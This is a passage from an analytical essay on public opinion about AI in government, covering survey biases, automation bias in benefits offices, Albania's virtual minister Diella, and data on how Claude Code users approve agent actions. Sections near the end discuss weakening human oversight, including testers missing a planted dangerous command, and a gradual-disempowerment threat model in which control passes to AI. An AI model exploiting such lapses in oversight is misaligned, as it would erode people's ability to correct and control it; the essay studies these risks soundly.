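Participants in the Global Dialogues can also vote on one another's ideas. One of the most widely shared is that humans should decide because they are affected by the decision, while the AI is not affected at all. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed. This objection does not depend on how well AI performs, which is consistent with the large majorities who would never let it set a criminal sentence or decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than humans. One weakness of the argument is that we usually want judges to have no personal stake in a case, so being unaffected can be a reason to trust a decision-maker. People may instead mean that those who make the rules should have to live under them, which is a reason to reject an AI lawmaker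 but not necessarily an AI that handles parking appeals.

In the ninth round, 67% of participants were under 35. This may be one reason they were so much warmer to AI assistance than the British respondents in Pickering and colleagues' survey, whose average age was almost 50. The other likely reason is whom the AI helps. People who doubt that politicians listen to them may want an AI adviser for themselves but see little point in giving one to their MP.

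### When politicians and AI decide together

Researchers use the term "hybrid decision-making" for politicians deciding with AI's support. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) surveyed 1,205 Germans to compare how legitimate a decision seems when humans make it alone and when they make it with AI support. The decision was where to build wind turbines, which is contentious in Germany. Half of Germans accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accept one within 500 metres of their home.

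People rated the all-human decision as slightly more legitimate, in terms of citizens' say, than the one politicians made with AI's support. Their ratings of the fairness of the procedure and of the decision's likely results did not differ detectably. If about 600 people judged each version, the experiment would probably have detected any difference larger than about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small.

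Even so, this was a much friendlier reception than general polls would suggest. Lünich and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. People may be more relaxed about AI when they read about a specific task with politicians still involved than when a pollster asks about AI in politics without giving details. The two measures are not strictly comparable, however, because someone can accept a decision as legitimate without having wanted AI involved.

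The researchers also tested whether a sense of crisis makes AI more acceptable. Some theorists argue that people will tolerate unusual measures once politicians present a problem as a threat to national security. Describing Germany's energy supply in this way had no significant effect on how people rated AI-supported decisions compared with all-human ones. This is weak evidence about real emergencies, since Germans had already experienced an energy crisis after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a short description may not have alarmed them further.

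Lünich and colleagues did not vary whether the politicians could reject the AI's recommendation, and neither their experiment nor the weights in the British studies show how much people value a veto on its own. The closest evidence is a British experiment by Horvath and colleagues (2023) on AI that processes permit applications. As Pickering and colleagues summarise it, people were more supportive when the system was accurate and transparent and gave applicants an accessible way to appeal, and less supportive when private companies took part or it was unclear who received the data. An appeal is a more limited human override than a veto, because it can reverse only one decision about one applicant, while a veto lets a council cancel a whole plan or stop using the system.

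People who have discussed the question at length also insist on human involvement, though they may not agree on what it means. The Belgian Foreign Ministry reports that a citizens' panel on AI was "very strongly" of the opinion that AI should never make decisions alone, in any of its applications, and that a human must always be involved. A council with a veto over an AI's budget would satisfy that principle, and so would an official who signs whatever the system produces. The principle rules out AI as sole ruler but does not specify how much power humans should keep.

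### An AI that nobody can overrule

Critics can object that these surveys reveal little about attitudes to rule by AI, because almost none of them describes an AI that nobody can overrule. The question about "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" doesn't specify whether MPs could take a decision back, and neither does CIP's option of an AI deciding on people's behalf. Both questions measure attitudes to delegation, and people who delegate a decision usually expect to be able to take it back.

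Support would probably fall further among most people if the question said that the AI's decisions were final, because someone who refuses to let an AI decide at all has little reason to accept one whose mistakes no one can correct. But some people might prefer an AI that no one can overrule. A resident who thinks her council is corrupt might want this because a council with a veto could cancel every decision that hurt its friends. Countries make their central banks independent for a similar reason, to keep politicians from setting interest rates to win the next election, although a legislature can still change the law that gives the bank its independence.

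The missing detail could also lead surveys to understate support for AI that decides under human control. Some of the British respondents who gave the lowest score may have pictured robots that no one could stop, and some of them might have given a higher score if they had known that Parliament could cancel any decision within a month. The evidence that people prefer AI to advise rather than rule is strong, but it does not show how they feel about an AI whose decisions stand unless humans step in. Governments are much more likely to adopt that arrangement than to appoint an AI ruler, since an agency can introduce it for permits or benefit claims without changing who is formally in charge.

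Researchers could close this gap with an inexpensive survey experiment that randomly assigns people to three groups. The first group would read that an AI sets the city's budget, the second that it does so but the council can cancel the budget within thirty days, and the third that it does so and nobody can cancel the budget. The difference between the second and third groups' answers would show how much people value the veto. Comparing the first group's answers with the other two would show which arrangement people have in mind when a survey doesn't specify one.

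## The view that many answers record no settled opinion

The view that people want AI to govern and the view that they want it only to advise both assume that poll respondents hold an opinion and report it. Some survey researchers doubt that many do. Respondents have a few seconds to judge an arrangement that hardly exists anywhere, and the pollster records whatever they pick. Researchers call an answer from someone with no settled opinion a nonattitude. If nonattitudes are common in these polls, they easily explain the gap between the 36.6% and the 3.7% in CIP's ninth Global Dialogue, because the wording of each question would have decided many participants' answers.

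Most of the evidence for nonattitudes is older than modern AI and concerns welfare, public spending and imaginary laws. It shows that people will answer questions they have never considered. It is harder to say how far that explains the figures on AI.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Around 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. According to HuffPost, which repeated the experiment with the polling firm YouGov in 2013, between 20% and 40% of Americans offered opinions in Bishop's surveys about fictitious or unknown laws. Bishop's team suspected that people disliked admitting ignorance to an interviewer, so in one experiment they offered a third answer, that the respondent had not thought much about the issue. The share giving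 an opinion fell from 24% to 4%.

The 2013 poll was online, with no interviewer to impress and an "unsure" option, and only 15% of the 334 people who saw the basic question gave an opinion. Two other groups, each of more than 600 people, read that a politician wanted to repeal the act. Naming a politician was enough to split answers by party, even though the act did not exist. When the politician was President Obama, 39% of Republicans disagreed with repeal, against 3% of Democrats. When it was the Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats disagreed, against 4% of Republicans.

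Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, did the same in Britain, asking about two invented bills in a face-to-face survey in August 2006. They offered the middle answer "neither support nor oppose" but no explicit "don't know". Fifteen percent of respondents gave an opinion on the Monetary Control Bill, and 11% gave one on the Agricultural Trade Bill. Between a fifth and a quarter chose the middle answer, probably to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill.

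Those who did give an opinion did not answer at random. They seem to have guessed what each bill was about and then answered from their existing politics. Supporters of the Monetary Control Bill outnumbered opponents two to one, and Labour voters were more favourable to the Agricultural Trade Bill than other voters. Sturgis and Smith suspect that Labour voters took it for a measure on aid and debt in poor countries, a topic in the news at the time. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to offer an opinion, whereas those who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to.

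People may make the same kind of guess when asked about AI running the country. One respondent may think of a chatbot that helped with a tax form, another of a film, and a third may hear only a proposal to replace politicians. Their answers will be far from random, and may accurately reflect what they think of chatbots or politicians without reflecting any view about who should hold public authority. The comparison with a fictitious law is limited because AI exists and most of CIP's participants have used it, but the government by AI that they are judging does not yet exist.

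### Asking the same person twice

The political scientist Philip Converse found nonattitudes by a different method in 1964. He compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in interviews about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

If 65 in 100 people give the same answer when asked a question twice, only 30 of them may hold a settled opinion. Suppose that everyone either holds a fixed opinion or answers as if by tossing a coin. The 30 with fixed opinions will all repeat their answers, and so will half of the other 70, by chance, which makes 65.

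People could also have changed their minds in two years, so Converse checked with a third interview. If opinions drift gradually, a person's latest answer should predict the next one better than an older answer does. In his data, the first answer predicted the third as well as the second answer did, as expected if some people never change their answers and the rest answer at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for only one question, on whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. It fitted the others less well, and Converse inferred that a small number of people had really changed sides on those.

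Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, describe the main objection to Converse's view. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most people's attitudes are stable, and that their answers vary because the questions are vague. If he is right, a poll question that specifies what the AI decides and who can overrule it should produce much steadier answers, whereas on Converse's view it will not help much because there is little opinion to measure. Achen's explanation suits polls about AI well, because so many of them don't specify the AI's powers.

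Zaller and Feldman proposed a third explanation, in which people hold several conflicting opinions. They used a pilot survey in which 457 Americans were interviewed by telephone in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. The questions covered a guaranteed standard of living, aid to black Americans and the level of government services. Half of the respondents said what came to mind about each question before answering it, and the other half did so afterwards. Respondents in the first group made about four relevant remarks per question on average, and even the least informed usually made one or two. This counts against the idea that much of the public has nothing in mind.

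Across the two interviews, about two-thirds of the people who discussed a question before answering it gave reasons on both sides. In May one schoolteacher wanted more government spending because the schools were in crisis. In June he wanted less because government was too big, and he did not mention schools. He had probably not changed his mind about either subject. People who repeated three or more reasons from one interview to the next gave the same answer every time, though there were only 11 to 13 such people per question.

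Answers about AI seem likely to be of this sort. Pickering and colleagues asked British and Japanese respondents how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that "AI scares me" and that AI has many beneficial applications. Average agreement with both statements was above the midpoint of 4 in each country, at 4.87 and 4.29 in the UK and 4.43 and 4.59 in Japan. A person who both fears AI and sees its benefits could favour AI in government on a day when the news is about corrupt ministers and oppose it when the news is about a faulty chatbot. Both answers would be sincere, but a pollster who called on only one of those days would overstate how firmly she held her opinion.

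### The habit of agreeing

People also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10% among human respondents. One proposed explanation is politeness, since disagreeing can feel like contradicting whoever wrote the questionnaire.

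Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a sample agree with any statement, and that 20% of the rest really think AI would decide better than elected representatives. Researchers give a random half of the sample the statement that AI would decide better, and the other half the statement that elected representatives would. Everyone has to agree or disagree.

| Group | Share of sample | Agree that AI would decide better | Agree that representatives would decide better |
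|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with anything | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Really prefers AI | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| Really prefers representatives | 64% | 0% | 64% |
| Total | 100% | 36% | 84% |

A newspaper with only the third column could report that more than a third of the public prefers AI. But the two totals add up to 120%, and they would add up to 100% if everyone had consistent views. The extra 20 points are the people who agree with anything. Subtracting them from the 36% leaves 16% of the public who prefer AI, which is 20% of the people who have real views.

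The subtraction works only if respondents must take a side. Suppose that a quarter of the people with real views on each side choose "neither" instead. Agreement then drops to 32% with one statement and 68% with the other. These add up to exactly 100%, so the subtraction gives zero acquiescence, although a fifth of the sample still agrees with everything.

CIP has not published a reversed version of its question, so nobody can do this calculation with its real figures. If 10% of participants agreed with anything, the 36.6% would mean that about 30% of the others thought AI would decide better. If 20% did, the figure would be about 21%. It would fall to 3.7%, the share who chose an AI to decide for them, only if about a third of participants agreed with anything, which is more than three times Krosnick's estimate. Acquiescence probably inflates the belief that AI would decide better, but it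 cannot account for most of the gap.

In IE University's 2021 poll, the countries with the most support for an algorithm in parliament also had the most support for letting an AI decide about visas. The habit of agreeing with statements also fails to explain this, because the visa question offered no statement to agree with.

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of how AI researchers use surveys, lists acquiescence alongside faults in the questionnaire itself, such as question order, leading wording and "double-barrelled" questions, which ask about two things at once. IE University's question about parliament was double-barrelled, so even someone with firm opinions had no accurate answer to choose if she wanted fewer politicians but no algorithm.

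### Careless and joking answers

Survey researchers, following Krosnick, say that respondents are satisficing when they give an acceptable answer with little thought instead of working out their real view. People do this more when a question is hard or vague and when they have little reason to care. They may agree with everything or pick answers at random, and random answers can make a rare opinion look common.

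The clearest demonstration concerns political violence in the United States. Earlier surveys had found that between 8% and 40% of Americans supported it, though such violence is rare. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) attributed much of this support to the questions. A widely used item asked respondents how justified it was for their own party to use violence, with five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers counted every answer except "not at all" as support, so someone who answered at random would be counted as a supporter four times in five.

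In one experiment by Westwood and colleagues, 31% of respondents failed a simple check on whether they had taken in what they read. If nobody supported violence but those 31% answered at random, the older question would still show 24.8% support (0.31 × 0.8).

Westwood and colleagues ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people in 2021, starting two days after the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Respondents read a short report of a specific act, such as an assault or a murder, and the researchers classed them as disengaged if they could not name the state where it took place. The surveys also asked whether people supported the suspect's actions, on a balanced scale with a neutral midpoint. The researchers estimated support for partisan violence at 2.9%, compared with a typical earlier estimate of 18.5%. Even under generous assumptions about the disengaged respondents, they put support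 at no more than 6.86%. Nearly all respondents wanted the suspects to face criminal charges.

The drop from 18.5% to 2.9% has more than one cause, because the new questions both offered better answer options and described particular crimes. Some people who would excuse violence in general may object to a specific murder. Forgetting the name of a state is also an imperfect sign that someone answered at random. These caveats don't change the arithmetic of the older scale, which applies to any poll.

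How much careless answers distort a result depends on how common the opinion is. Suppose that 10% of respondents answer at random and half of those say yes. If 2% of the others support a proposal, the poll will show 6.8% support, more than three times the true figure, but if 50% of them support it, the poll will show the correct 50%. Joking respondents distort results more, since they prefer the outrageous answer. If 3% of a sample chose an AI ruler as a joke and 1% of the rest meant it, about three-quarters of the recorded supporters would be joking.

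This correction therefore matters most for the small figures. If a tenth of CIP's participants had picked at random from a list of five ways to settle community matters, they would account for two of the 3.7 percentage points for an AI that decides, and fewer than 2% of the others would have chosen it seriously. In the Rasmussen Reports poll of likely voters under 40, 35% supported giving an AI control of the world's largest militaries. If two of the five possible answers counted as support, and as many as 31% of the voters answered at random, support among the rest would still be about 33%. Careless answering narrows the gap between the high and low figures, so sceptics have to explain that gap by wording, guesswork and acquiescence.

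Careless answers may also exaggerate differences between groups. Westwood and colleagues found that disengaged respondents made the link between support for violence and the traits associated with it look four times stronger than it was. If young people click through online surveys faster than older people do, carelessness could explain part of the age gap in support for government by AI. None of the pollsters who report the gap has published a check for this.

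### What the UK and Japan survey can tell

Pickering and colleagues come closer than most to recording who had no opinion, although they did not set out to measure this. They surveyed 1,322 people in the UK and 2,611 in Japan, and respondents could answer "don't know". The analysis included only 990 and 2,117 of them, leaving out a quarter of the British sample and 19% of the Japanese sample.

These shares are upper limits on how many people had no opinion about AI, because the analysis left out anyone who skipped a question it used, even if the question was about their left–right position or their trust in the government. If everybody left out had no view on AI making decisions for politicians, the share of Britons who firmly rejected it would fall from nearly 80% to about 59%. If they also had no view on AI helping MPs, the share that favoured it would be at most about 22%, rather than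 at most 30%.

Other survey results suggest that most of the remaining answers had real content. Random answers should not be predictable from anything else about a person. Yet the ten traits and attitudes that Pickering and colleagues considered, including age, ideology and fear of AI, accounted for 27% of the variation in British answers about AI helping MPs and 13% for AI deciding. The Japanese figures were 15% and 12%. In both countries, people who agreed that AI scared them also gave lower support to both uses. A habit of agreeing, or of ticking high numbers, would have produced the opposite pattern.

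Careless answering also cannot explain why the Japanese were so much more open to AI making decisions. Random answers on a scale from 1 to 5 average 3. The British average was 1.40 and the Japanese 2.21, so if the Japanese felt as the British did, about half of them would have had to answer at random. Some Japanese respondents may still have chosen the middle of the scale to avoid committing themselves, as Sturgis and Smith think their British respondents did with the invented bills.

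### Steady totals and weak opinions

Defenders of the polls reply that repeated surveys produce similar totals, which random answers should not. Over three rounds in 2025, CIP found little change in the belief that AI would make better decisions. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a longer series of surveys that asked Americans almost every week from 2020 to 2022 how strongly they supported or opposed AI development. The average never fell below the midpoint of the scale in 82 weeks.

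Totals can stay steady even when many people answer at random, though. If 200 out of 1,000 people always agree that AI would decide better, 480 always disagree, and 320 toss a coin, about 360 will agree in every round. Chance will usually move the total by less than one percentage point, but about 160 people will change their answer each time. The poll would show steady support of 36%, although only 20% of the sample would have a settled view in favour. Something must still keep the average in place, such as a common reaction to the wording or to the word "AI". To find out whether the same people agree each time, researchers have to interview them again.

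A better reply is that weak opinions still count in politics. The vote of someone with a passing liking for AI counts as much as the vote of someone who has studied it for years. Many people who vote in referendums on obscure questions presumably form their views during the campaign.

But that reply also implies that today's polls are poor forecasts. In the 2013 experiment on the fictitious law, partisans opposed a repeal they knew nothing about once they heard that the other side wanted it. If a party leader proposed seats for an AI, supporters and opponents would probably divide along party lines, and the present 37% or 51% would be a poor guide to their new positions. Converse went further and argued that people without real beliefs on an issue have little political effect on it, since they do not write to newspapers or change their vote because of it. On that account, the most useful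 figure is the share of people who care about the issue, which the usual polls about government by AI do not measure.

### Tests that would settle it

Several inexpensive tests could show how much of the support comes from people with no settled opinion. The simplest is to give opposite statements to random halves of a sample. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the combined total would be about five points, enough to detect acquiescence at Krosnick's 10%. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports a large American survey on AI, comes close to this by including some reversed questions, for example on regulation that slows AI down. The researchers did not vary the wording systematically because they worried about the questionnaire's length.

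Researchers could also ask the same people the same question three times, a few weeks apart. If nearly everybody who said AI would decide better said so again, the sceptical view would be hard to defend. If a third of them switched sides, Converse's comparison of the first and third answers would help to show whether they were changing their minds or guessing. None of the polls on government by AI described so far reports how many people gave the same answer twice.

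Another test would be to offer a random half of the sample a "haven't thought much about this" answer. Support should fall by less than it did for Bishop's fictitious law, since AI is familiar, but a fall from 37% to 15% would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the public wants AI to govern. People with real but weak opinions may also choose this answer, so the share who choose it overstates the number of nonattitudes, just as a question without it understates them.

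Finally, researchers can ask people what they were thinking of. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes a follow-up to the dispute over political violence in which an AI system interviewed respondents about their answers. Some had taken "force" to mean legal pressure or struggles abroad. According to the researcher's account in TribLive, almost 15% said violence could sometimes be justified, but many had in mind cases such as the American Revolution or the French Resistance, and only about 3% were thinking of the United States today.

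A similar interview could ask people who want AI to make political decisions which decisions they mean, and whether they imagined that anyone could cancel those decisions. It would have to record their original answers before the conversation began. In the violence study, opinions became more polarised after the interviewer clarified the question, which suggests that the conversation was forming some opinions rather than uncovering them.

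## The view that people give up control in practice whatever they say

On this view, authority passes to AI through habit, convenience and official decisions made without consulting the public, so better survey questions would measure people's opinions more accurately but not show who ends up deciding. In CIP's ninth Global Dialogue, only 3.7% chose an AI to decide community matters for them, but few people will ever face that choice, so the figure may be a poor predictor of how they will live. CIP warns that "democratic surrender could become the default option".

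An AI can gain control when people let it act for them without checking what it does, or when officials let it decide matters for other people, who may never find out.

### From advice to authority

Suppose a benefits office introduces an AI system that recommends whether to approve each claim. The officers still decide, so the AI has an advisory role, which is the role survey respondents object to least. Even so, authority can move to the system step by step, with no change in the rules.

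On this view, people start to give up control when an AI system's advice is usually right. If a system advising on claims gets 20 in every 1,000 wrong, an officer who works through every file herself will agree with it 49 times out of 50, and most of her effort will seem wasted.

Checking then becomes a formality. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two errors that result from automation bias. In an omission error, an officer overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, she follows the system's advice although the evidence contradicts it, for example by rejecting a claim when the payslips in the file show that the claimant qualifies. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and neither do explicit instructions to verify the system. Experts are susceptible too. London police officers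 who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

After a few years the officers begin to lose the skill they would need to check the system's work, because they get less practice at working through claims. New recruits may never learn how. Green draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating part of a job can make the rest harder. An organisation adopts a system because it outperforms its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging somebody else's prediction is also harder than making one's own.

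By the last step, the officer still has the legal power to override the system, but she has neither the time nor the knowledge to disagree with it. The system determines almost every outcome, although its official role is still to advise.

Green found that governments rely heavily on this kind of override. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. An agency can technically comply with a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each one. The seven documents that require "meaningful" input don't define it, and their main remedy, explaining the algorithm's reasoning to the official, can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more.

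Green thinks such rules do harm because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto junior staff. After the Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said the technology had not failed.

However, some of Green's evidence shows people keeping their authority. Judges in several parts of the United States often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and detain more people as a result. Green considers this another failure of oversight because the overrides tend to make decisions worse, but the judges have still kept their power. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green's study predates ChatGPT and deals mainly with risk scores and facial recognition.

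### From one office to the whole state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to entire societies. They think states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and because officials can refuse orders. As AI takes over this work, the state needs its citizens less, even if elections continue. The closest existing parallel they give is the "rentier state", which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to the public.

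Governments would have several reasons to rely on AI. They compete with other states, AI administration is likely to be cheaper, and AI officials that remain under control do not take bribes or build their own power bases. Politicians might come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Humans would then "nominally maintain sovereignty", while citizens and even politicians would have little influence on the main decisions. Anyone reviewing those decisions might need another AI to do it.

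In this account, people could give up control to AI even if no AI sought power and the public never approved of the result. Ministers and managers would only have to make choices that each looked sensible at the time. Large majorities against AI rulers would offer little protection, because control would pass to AI through many separate software purchases that the public doesn't vote on.

The argument is theoretical, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how far any government has moved in this direction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The largest claims do need that assumption, because a state can hardly do without its citizens' labour unless AI becomes able to replace most of it. The benefits office example depends on it less, because officers could stop checking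 a system that never improves, as long as it is right often enough to seem trustworthy.

### What people let AI agents do

The clearest recent evidence about behaviour comes from AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports what people say they want from agents, based on the sixth Global Dialogue, which had more than a thousand participants. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical steps, even if that made the agents slower. Among those who used AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI made an error.

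In the same round, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. This is close to the 36.6% in the ninth round and is another reason to doubt the 58% in CIP's review of 2025.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published data on how people use Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software. At the time of the company's first study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

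New users therefore kept at least some approvals in about 80% of sessions, which happens to match the eight in ten in CIP's survey. Behaviour and stated preference differ only among more experienced users. Part of that difference may arise because people who dislike supervising an agent closely, or who trust it from the start, are more likely to reach 750 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that users gradually come to trust the agent, though it adds that some may be adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

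A second Anthropic study, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. To test how well people check, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

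At the average rate, the benefits office would catch about three of the 20 errors in every 1,000 claims. The real rate for benefits officers could be much higher or lower. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that approval requests work badly.

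An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its apps. One AI system now acts and another reviews it, much as Kulveit and colleagues expected of governments. If the figures hold outside the test, the automated check is safer than asking a tired person to approve every command. But many users will let an AI do the checking without having decided to, since people tend to keep the default, as Bambauer and Risch's respondents did.

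| What people said or did | Share |
|---|---|
| Preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings (CIP, sixth round) | about 80% |
| Wanted a person to step in after errors (daily work users, CIP, sixth round) | 94% |
| Sessions run without any approval, new users (Anthropic) | about 20% |
| Sessions run without any approval, users with 750 sessions (Anthropic) | over 40% |
| Permission requests approved by users (Anthropic) | 97% |
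| Testers who refused a dangerous command (Anthropic) | 13.6% |

The table compares different people facing different stakes, so it cannot show that anyone's behavior contradicts their stated views. Anthropic's users are mostly writing software, and the company estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions through its developer interface are irreversible. CIP asked about money and medicine, and found that hardly anyone yet lets an AI handle their finances. Someone could sensibly insist on approving every bank transfer while letting an agent edit files.

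Experienced users still pay attention to what Claude Code does. They interrupt it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. People seem to use their judgement when they review a whole plan and to stop using it when they face many small requests. If officials are similar, a council that debates an AI's draft budget once a year may keep more control than an officer who approves its recommendations all day.

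### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join his government. Until then it had been a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The newspaper Dawn (2025) reported that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and that Rama promised the tenders would be entirely free of corruption.

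Diella's legal powers were far smaller than this suggests. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the presidential decree approving the 16 cabinet members did not list Diella. A separate article of the decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, meaning a human. CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that the president avoided calling the role a ministerial post when journalists asked him whether the appointment broke the constitution. The Albanian government's website nevertheless describes Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

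Diella had a title but no legal power of its own, and any authority it exercised would have been Rama's. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it made decisions. By February 2026 Rama himself was denying that the government delegated final decisions to Diella, whose job was to process data and give quick answers, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026).

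The public also had little say in the appointment. CP24 reported that parliament would vote on the cabinet but that it was unclear whether Rama would ask for a vote on Diella. A vote on the 16 ministers would not have covered Diella, since the decree left it out. Policy analysts writing for European Western Balkans (2025) complained that the appointment had no constitutional basis and that there was no public debate beforehand.

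A year later the government was still planning the system that would give Diella a real part in tenders. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an official account of the plan, Rama says work on the new system is ready to begin. Diella would oversee technical specifications, calculation of price limits and evaluation of bids, while decision-making would "remain human". The agency separately reported that the economy minister hoped to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of the following year.

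So far, Diella is a weak example of people losing control to AI. It shows that a government can announce a transfer of power without asking anyone, but the transfer did not happen. The planned system fits the theory better. Whoever writes the specifications and scores the bids largely determines who wins, so the official who signs the contract may have little left to decide. Green warns that governments present an algorithm as better than people when they want credit for it, then point out that people make the final decision when critics object. Rama has described the AI in both ways. Austria's employment service did the same with an algorithm for assessing job seekers, praising its objectivity and then defending it as a mere "second opinion".

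Diella also raises the question of who controls the AI. El País reports that anti-corruption prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that developed it, and her deputy, under house arrest in a case that includes alleged rigging of public tenders. If the allegations are true, Albanians who hoped an AI would save them from corrupt officials were offered one built by such officials.

### Using a tool and consenting to be ruled

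The main reply is that people who use a tool have not agreed to obey it. A programmer who lets an agent run without approval can stop it, undo most of its work or switch to a competitor, and the agent's edits bind nobody else. A person whose benefit claim an AI has rejected can do none of these things. An Albanian who gets a certificate through Diella has shown that she needed the certificate, not that she accepts government by AI. If this reply is right, surveys are still the better guide to what people would accept, because respondents were at least asked about government.

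The reply is right about consent, so 40% of coding sessions cannot be treated as 40% support for government by AI. But the view holds that authority can pass to AI without consent, and officials, rather than the people affected, make the most important decisions. Someone who refuses to let an AI decide her claim may be unable to stop it if the office has already bought the system. Elections and courts can still give her a way to do so, but only if she knows that the AI is in effect deciding.

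To show that authority has passed in this way, researchers would need evidence about both control and consent. They can measure control by asking officials to make a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation. In the road-budget example, a council that first wants to spend 40 million dollars, sees an AI's proposal of 60 million and settles on 55 million has given the AI a weight of 75%, whatever its official role:

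*w* = (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75

Officials may give an AI's recommendations a high weight only because the AI had good reasons, so researchers would also have to plant errors, as Anthropic did, and see whether officials catch them. If officials still give the recommendations a high weight when they are wrong, and catch fewer errors each year, their power to override the AI is becoming nominal. An agency could test whether its staff have lost skills by switching the system off for a month and comparing their decisions with those they made before they had it.

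Evidence about consent would come from what the public or its representatives had approved. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the use in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. If an agency had approval for an advisory system, but tests showed that its officers accepted nearly all of the system's advice, including planted errors, authority would have passed to the system without consent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for whole states, including how complex legislation becomes, how large a part AI plays in making policy, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes. Complexity is the least convincing of these, because human lawyers can also write laws that few people understand.

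The view would look much weaker if officials caught errors planted in an AI system's recommendations as often after five years of using it as in the first month, or if a newly elected council could change what the system recommends as easily as it can replace a budget director.

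## Whether the decision is moral or technical

The surveys and experiments described so far cover decisions as different as a coffee shop's gift card and the command of the world's largest militaries. People may want AI to make some of these decisions and not others, which would explain part of the gap between the high and low figures without assuming that respondents were confused or insincere. The usual suggestion is that people accept AI for technical decisions and resist it for moral ones.

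A decision is technical when people agree on the goal and evidence can show which option reaches it, as in choosing which of two water mains to replace first to prevent a burst. It is moral when people disagree about the goal or about who should bear the burden. If people accept AI decisions in general, those who would let it choose the water main should be about as willing to let it decide who pays for the repair. If they accept AI only for technical decisions, a poll about AI "running the country" mostly measures which tasks respondents had in mind.

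### Life-and-death decisions

The best-known evidence that people object to machines in moral matters comes from *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), in which the psychologists Bigman and Gray report nine studies of Americans and Canadians recruited online. In the first six, randomly assigned groups read that either a human or a machine would make a decision, and rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5.

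| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, average of a failed and a successful version | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |

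In the last four rows, the human and the machine made the same choice with the same result, so people were not simply assuming that the machine would choose badly. The gap was slightly narrower when the surgery succeeded than when the child died, but this may be because the version with the successful surgery also left out a statement that the machine totally lacked compassion.

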